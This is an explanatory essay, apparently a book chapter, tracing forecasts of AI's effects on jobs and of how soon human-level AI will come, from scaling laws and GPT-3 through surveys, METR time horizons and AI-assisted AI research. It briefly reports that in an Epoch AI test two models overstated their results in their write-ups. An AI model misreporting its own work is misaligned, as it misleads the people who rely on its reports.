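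Pew had invited people known for their views on technology and let them choose whether to reply, so the percentages do not represent any profession. They show that by 2014 many well-informed people expected net job losses within about ten years. In 2025 the United States had about 20 million more jobs than in 2014, and unemployment was a little over 4%. Nobody can say how many jobs there would have been without AI, but the mass unemployment that many of the 48% feared had not happened by then.

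In February 2014 the University of Chicago asked a panel of 44 leading American economists whether automation had historically reduced employment in the United States. Stevenson (2019) reports in *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning* that 88% thought it had not, 4% thought it had and 8% were uncertain, with answers weighted by confidence.

They were much less sure about the future. In September 2017, 44% of the panel agreed that robots and AI would substantially increase long-term unemployment in rich countries if labour-market institutions and job training stayed the same, while 26% disagreed and 31% were uncertain. Nobody disagreed that the gains could be large enough to compensate the workers who lost out, but Stevenson found that economists doubted governments would pay that compensation.

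Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, saw no contradiction between the two polls. She thought the first was about the long run, in which people find new work, and the second about the disruption before they find it. That is plausible, but the first question was also about known history, while the second was about machines that did not yet exist. She added that work had declined over the long run in ways people welcomed. Children in rich countries no longer had jobs, adults worked fewer hours, and people spent more years in retirement.

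### What industrial robots had done

Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University measured how industrial robots, such as the welding arms in car factories, affected employment between 1990 and 2007. They first circulated their study, *Robots and Jobs*, in 2017 and published the final version in 2020.

A local boom or slump might affect both robots and jobs, so they predicted how many robots each area would get based on its existing industries, rather than using the actual number. If car makers add ten robots for every thousand workers, a town where 40% of workers make cars should get four per thousand, and a town where 10% do should get one. They used European data on the spread of robots in each industry to avoid counting changes peculiar to the United States. They then checked whether employment had fallen more in the areas where they predicted more robots.

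Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers in an area reduced the share of people in work there by about 0.4 percentage points compared with other areas. Robots also make goods cheaper for people elsewhere, which creates some jobs. After allowing for this, they estimated that the national share of people in work fell by 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs, and that wages fell by 0.42%.

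This was good evidence that machines could reduce employment across a whole region, which the usual reply to Rifkin had made seem unlikely. The national loss was still small, at about 0.3% of American jobs over 17 years, and that figure is less certain than the local one because it depends on a model of trade between areas. A study of Germany by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots had reduced factory employment but new service jobs had made up for the loss.

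### Mnuchin and Hinton

In March 2017 Steven Mnuchin, the US Treasury secretary, told the news site Axios that the loss of American jobs to AI was "not even on our radar screen" and was 50 to 100 years away. Summers, a former Treasury secretary, compared this in a newspaper column to denying climate change. Mnuchin later explained that he had meant something like R2-D2, the robot in *Star Wars*, and that he knew robots and driverless cars were already changing work. On this account he was dismissing human-level AI, not automation in general. Even so, he was far too confident. Within ten years, AI systems were doing part of the work in many office jobs, and economists were searching employment statistics for their effects.

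Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of AlexNet, had made the opposite mistake a few months before Mnuchin spoke. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run over the edge of a cliff but has not yet looked down, and said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

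Hinton was partly right about the technology. Programs learned to find many kinds of disease in scans, sometimes as well as specialists. A Swedish trial of 80,000 women reported its first results in 2023. Doctors who used AI to screen for breast cancer found at least as many cancers as doctors without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. But most programs detected only a few conditions, and many did worse in hospitals whose scanners or patients differed from those in their training data.

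Hinton was wrong about the jobs. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,200 or so training places in radiology and struggled to fill their vacancies for radiologists. The New York Times reported that year that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, although it used hundreds of AI models. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, and hospitals were ordering more scans. Regulators and insurers still generally expected a doctor to take responsibility for the result. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

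## 2020 to 2023: language models overtake the forecasts

The programs that read medical scans in 2016 each did one job and needed thousands of images that doctors had labelled for it. Building human-level AI this way would have meant repeating the work for every task a person can do. Around 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a single network could learn many tasks from ordinary text, and that it improved predictably as they made it larger.

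### Predicting the next word

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training resembles AlexNet's:

1. The network takes in a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. The training software checks which token actually came next. The error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token.
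3. The software adjusts the weights to reduce the error and goes on to more text.

Suppose the passage is "The capital of France is" and the next word is "Paris". If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 25%, the error is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. At 50% the error is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero.

Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. To predict well, the network has to learn whatever helps, including spelling, grammar, facts about France and sometimes the steps of a calculation. Most large language models use the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. It can draw on all the earlier tokens in a passage at once, and it runs efficiently on chips that do many calculations in parallel.

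### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the error changes with size. They trained networks with anything from 768 weights to 1.5 billion. The error fell as a power of the number of weights, the amount of text and the amount of computation, as long as the other two were not holding it back. For a network with N weights and plenty of text, they found:

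error = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

With a billion weights, the number in brackets is 88,000, and 88,000^0.076 is 2.38. The last column shows the probability of the right token that corresponds to each error:

| Weights | Error | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 19% |

Each tenfold increase in model size multiplies the error by 0.84. The exponent for computation is only about 0.05, so halving the error takes roughly a million times as much computation. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, such laws are rules that fit a certain range of experiments and should not be read as theorems.

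Still, the trend for computation held over a range of more than a millionfold, and the design of the network hardly mattered. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the error of one with 48 narrower layers. In 1998 Hanson had asked Moravec why faster computers should help when nobody knew how to write the program. Kaplan and colleagues had a partial answer for language models. A company could estimate how much a larger model would reduce the error before paying for it, but the formula could not predict what the model would be able to do.

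Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training over 400 models, they concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The earlier team had not adjusted its training schedule to the amount of text, which distorted its results.

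To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's weights and more than four times the text, and it did better on a large range of tests. Their formula also has a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly:

error = floor + (part due to limited size) + (part due to limited text)

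Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, and estimated the numbers again. By their estimates the floor is 1.82. Gopher's error is 0.18 above it, with 0.05 due to size and 0.13 due to text. Chinchilla's is 0.16 above it, with 0.08 from each. (These errors are not comparable with those in the table, because they depend on the text and the set of tokens.)

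The usual rule of thumb is now to train a model on about 20 tokens of text for each weight, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The largest models of 2020 and 2021 were trained on only one or two tokens per weight, so companies could make much better models without buying more computation, which few forecasters could have known.

### GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how it was trained on 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia. As the researchers increased computation another hundredfold, the error stayed close to the predicted curve.

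Earlier language models needed further training for each task, usually on thousands of examples. GPT-3 could often perform a task after the user typed in a few examples. Someone who wanted translations could write three English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and then a fourth English word. The most likely continuation is the French equivalent of that fourth word. The network's weights do not change, so it can answer quiz questions a moment later.

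Given examples of this kind, GPT-3 correctly answered 71% of the questions in one quiz collection, more than the best system built for the task. It scored 65% on analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, where applicants had averaged 57%. Readers who tried to tell its short news articles from real ones were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

GPT-3 could also do arithmetic, which nobody had set out to teach it. It added two-digit numbers perfectly, three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, and four-digit numbers correctly about a quarter of the time. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found just 17, so memorization cannot explain the result. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one. A smaller version, with 13 billion weights, got only about half the two-digit sums right. Addition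 improved abruptly between the two sizes, even though the error in predicting text fell smoothly.

GPT-3 was the first strong evidence that one method, at a large enough scale, might serve for many mental tasks. Earlier systems such as R1, whose rules could only configure computers, and AlphaGo, which could only play Go, were much narrower. GPT-3 was still far from human-level AI. It produced confident-sounding falsehoods, repeated itself, and did little better than chance on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues also left open whether it learned new tasks from the examples it was given or only recognised tasks from its training.

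### Forecasts that can be scored

Unlike forecasts of human-level AI, forecasts of test results soon come due. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for some. His group had helped to create two difficult tests. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as law and medicine. Forecasters on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate predictions, estimated the best score any AI system would reach on these and two vision tests by 30 June 2022:

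| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the network | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both results for language models fell outside the range that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising*, Steinhardt (2022) told a workshop that progress on MATH had been much faster than predicted. He had been surprised when the forecasters predicted a score of about 52% by 2025, and had thought it too optimistic.

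The forecast for MATH missed by so much partly because of timing. The record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, and Google announced it on the last day that counted. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, slightly below the forecast. But the forecasters had still expected scores to reach 50% about three years later than they did, and a different model had set the record on MMLU.

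Some forecasters learned from this quickly. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt found that his own new forecasts and those on the website Metaculus had been about right for both MATH and MMLU. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU had again been far too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reported the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

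| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal.

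All four outcomes depended on better language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. The forecasters expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they did not underrate technology in general. Across the 38 questions the institute had scored, neither group did better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Forecasters usually do well to expect little change, but that approach failed badly for AI.

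These scores are little help in judging who is right about the more distant future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months about threats to humanity, including AI, without either group changing the other's mind much. The people who forecast best in the short run held no distinctive view on these threats.

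Later forecasts of test scores were much closer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped score 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they underestimated AI companies' revenue, even though half of them expected HLMI by 2030. They forecast a combined annual revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

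### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was an improved descendant of GPT-3, further trained to follow instructions in a conversation using examples of good answers and people's ratings of its replies. Researchers had seen most of its abilities before, but now anyone could try it for free in a web browser. By a widely quoted estimate, it had 100 million users within two months.

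GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, a year after Chinchilla's 67.5%. It also got the top grade on AP US History, a high-school exam that includes essays. In 2016, machine-learning researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in about 2026.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass, with a score in the top 10% of candidates. Eric Martínez of MIT later objected that OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with a group that included many people retaking the exam after failing. Against a more typical group, he put its score, which was still a pass, below the 69th percentile.

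Passing the exam did not mean that a language model could do a lawyer's work. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Economists soon began to study which jobs such programs could change, but many AI researchers were more concerned with how long human-level AI would now take.

### Three changes of mind

Geoffrey Hinton had thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further. In May 2023 he announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he now guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He gave two main reasons:

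- The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and the largest language models had perhaps one trillion. Yet a model like GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person. Hinton had spent decades assuming that making networks more like the brain would improve them, and he now suspected that their way of learning was already better than the brain's.
- Thousands of copies of a network can each learn from different data and then share the changes to their weights. People can only pass on what they know slowly, mostly in words.

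The second reason is stronger. Language models had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so their knowledge of facts does not necessarily mean that they learn better than people do.

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, another pioneer of deep learning, had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. In August 2023 he wrote that he was 90% confident it would take between 5 and 20 years. When ChatGPT appeared, he at first looked for its flaws and found them reassuring. Over the following months he became more impressed by how well it handled language, which he hadn't expected from a machine for decades. He thought AI mainly lacked slow, deliberate reasoning, and that researchers might soon add it.

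Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had to revise his expectations the most. In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he had guessed that a program would need general intelligence to beat everyone at chess, which Deep Blue disproved. As late as June 2022, he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3's answers revealed a "mind-boggling hollowness". Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 had answered October 2016.

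A year later he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought that machines as intelligent as people were too far off to worry about, and he now feared that they would soon leave people far behind, though he gave no date. His reason was partly theoretical. He had long argued that thought depends on loops in which a mind observes itself, but a transformer produces each token by passing signals through its layers in one direction. He had not expected such a system to converse so intelligently.

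The changed views of three famous researchers don't show what the field as a whole thought, and newspapers are more likely to report a change of mind than a settled opinion. Hinton had also been too confident seven years earlier, when he predicted that AI would soon outperform radiologists. Hofstadter's case is the most informative of the three, because he had published reasons for expecting language models to fail and then saw them do what he had thought they couldn't.

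### LeCun's objections

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He saw the same models but did not change his mind. He expected machines to surpass people eventually, but he thought language models were the wrong route and called fears of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous".

One of his arguments was mathematical. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being right (0.99^100), and an answer of 1,000 tokens has almost none. The calculation is correct, but it assumes the model can never recover from a mistake. Later models often corrected their errors, and they solved hard problems by writing thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering.

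LeCun also argued that text contains too little about the world. In early 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had received from text. But much of what people see hardly changes from one moment to the next, and people blind from birth reason as well as anyone else.

In January 2022 he had already predicted that no language model, however large, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. A little over a year later, GPT-4 could answer questions about such situations.

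LeCun's best evidence came from physical work. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and no robot in 2023 could clear the table and load the dishwasher in an unfamiliar house. Like Moravec, LeCun thought that such skills need an understanding that a machine good at exams may lack. He proposed training networks to predict what will happen in the physical world and to plan with those predictions. Machines might reach human-level AI without this understanding if the term covers only mental tasks, but they could not reach HLMI, which covers every task.

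In a March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that the scaling laws measure how well a network predicts words, not how well it understands, and that nothing guarantees they will continue to hold. He was right that larger models would go on inventing facts, but Minerva three months later and GPT-4 a year later showed that progress had not yet stalled.

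### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey of researchers in the summer of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, and again in the autumn of 2023. The years come from averaging the respondents' curves, as in 2016:

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

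The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year over the six years that included GPT-3's release, and then by 13 years in little more than a year.

Sampling probably explains little of this. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about four times as many as the year before, because the organisers invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) found that this had no notable effect on the answers. Nonresponse is a harder problem, because only 15% of those invited took part. Different kinds of researchers may have responded after a year of headlines about AI, and nobody can check what the other 85% thought.

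As in 2016, wording had a large effect on the dates. In 2023, people asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities by fixed years implied 34 years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, estimate that such differences can move a date by 10 to 15 years, as much as the shift between the surveys. But the organisers used both forms of the question each time and weighted them equally, so wording cannot easily explain a change from one year to the next. Even the 34-year figure was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

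Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for full automation had moved 26 years later for no obvious reason, so more than half of the 48-year move earlier that then followed only reversed that change.

The respondents changed their minds much less about particular tasks. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates could not move much earlier. The respondents still thought some intellectual work was distant, and expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem.

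Most of the 13-year shift in HLMI was therefore probably a real change of opinion, though not a new consensus. When Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations, the chance reached 50% in 2073. A quarter of the researchers put the chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. According to a report by Sarma and colleagues, whose first draft was written mostly by language models, this survey was still the most recent large survey of experts in early 2026.

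## 2024 to 2026: how soon human-level AI is expected now

In 2023, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a Millennium Prize problem. A proof made with AI settled one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, three years later, in November 2026. Since GPT-4, companies had trained language models to reason at length before answering and connected them to software that lets them work through a long task step by step.

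### Models that reason and act

GPT-4 normally started its answer at once. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which first wrote out a long chain of reasoning, where it could try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Models learn to do this in an extra stage of training called reinforcement learning:

1. The model attempts a problem many times and writes out its reasoning each time.
2. A program checks every answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or by running the code that the model wrote.
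3. The training software adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the successful attempts become more likely.

Suppose a model solves an equation in two of ten attempts, both times checking its answer by putting it back into the equation. Training then makes the model check its answers more often, on other equations too, although nobody told it to. This training needs a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right, so it has worked best in mathematics and programming. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

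An agent is a model that works in a loop. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. So an agent can fix a program much as a person does, by running it, reading the error message and trying something else.

### The time horizon

A test with a top score of 100% stops being useful once models get close to it. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure without such a limit, the length of the tasks that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works:

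1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a smooth curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
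4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at four hours and k at 1, an invented agent would do as follows:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
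|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

Its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is only one hour. Both figures measure the difficulty of the tasks, which agents usually finish several times faster than people.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives estimates from an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The last row of the table comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

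| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

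METR estimates that the horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 89 days counting only from 2024. The difference greatly affects forecasts, because the horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year at the slower rate and 17-fold at the faster one.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later she wrote that this felt much too conservative. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, and warned that it could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR had too few long tasks. In January only 31 of its tasks were longer than eight hours, and it had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

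*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents the newest version of METR's task set, which includes far longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did poorly when METR asked them to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of these tests useful.

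### How far to trust it

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the rapid growth of 2023 and 2024 less impressive than it looked, and the growth since then more impressive.

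The larger problem is that METR's tasks, unlike most work, come with complete instructions and produce results that software can score. The people METR times are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee roughly two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

OpenAI has published figures on the work its researchers give to agents. As Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents finished 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

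In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares such figures with forecasts based on METR's. He extends METR's results to get an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. His estimates from work inside OpenAI and Google are about 12 and 9 minutes, or 133 and 177 times shorter. When he compares the two kinds of estimate for the same models, the gap is smaller but still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

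Critics told Naam that some real requests may be impossible, which could explain part of the gap. If 15% of requests are impossible and a model completes 90% of the others, it succeeds 77% of the time and has no 80% horizon, however short the tasks. But OpenAI's figures also show success falling only from 80% on 12-minute tasks to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. This suggests that length matters less in real work than in METR's tests, and that other difficulties matter more. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read METR's horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to a machine.

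### Proofs and saturated tests

The AI results that impressed people most in 2026 were in mathematics. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The same month, they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used to argue that many problems are hard for any computer. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used it as an example of a problem for which mathematicians seldom try to predict a solution date. The machine-learning researchers of 2016 had not expected AI to regularly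 produce theorems for the top mathematics journals until about 2059.

AI models also reached high scores on tests that were meant to stay difficult for them. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026. People could solve all of it, but the leading models scored below 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard software.

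All of these problems have checkable answers. Epoch AI tried a more open-ended task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

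Epoch AI also tested six models on some of its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Two of the six had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

AI models still get some easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, collects 544 questions that people find simple but that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, on repeated tries and slightly changed versions, the average fell to 86%. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Such rare mistakes matter most in long jobs, as LeCun had argued, unless the model detects and corrects them.

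### AI that does AI research

Forecasters pay special attention to AI research because a machine that can do it might help build its successor. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to a securities filing, Claude also wrote more than 90% of the code the company added in September.

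Even if AI does a large share of the work, progress may not speed up, because the remaining part may hold everything up. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up progress there, and published its conclusions on 5 November. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

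The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders also cannot check it properly. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

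A small experiment gives some support. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single, well-defined task and no group working without AI, so it shows only that the newer model was more useful than the older one.

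OpenAI similarly announced in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

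The companies have commercial reasons to describe their progress this way. But in July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including the head of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and asks the American government to support ways of slowing it down. Asking for ways to slow down is poor advertising, so it is better evidence that the signatories believe what they say.

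METR itself was more cautious about the models it tested. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the limit of the model's abilities, but the model made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. In a November summary, METR (2026) judged it unlikely that the next version, Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research.

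### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, regularly questions AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms an employee who is better than 90% of their colleagues, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
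- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This is close to human-level AI. HLMI is a stricter standard because it includes physical tasks and requires the machine to be cheaper than a person.

Panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The experts' median answer was 80%. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it does. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

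People who quote 2050 often leave out the 80%. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving at all, and half of that chance falls before 2050, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. By 2065 it is 60%. The overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between the two, in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

LEAP's experts have tended to underestimate short-term progress. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a very hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the results came out, though that was only five of fifteen problems. In spring 2026 the experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4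 hours by the end of the year, and Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

An earlier LEAP question led to a dispute over how to interpret the answers. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

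Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario and someone who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%, so the answer doesn't show how sure they are. In December 2025 the institute corrected its report to state that experts expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

The critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, with AI completing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. People who expected less had no slower scenario to choose. One of the institute's researchers replied that "best matching" covered slower progress too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The correction does not affect the 2050 date, because in 2026 the institute asked directly for probabilities and years.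 That date still depends on when a majority of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it does.

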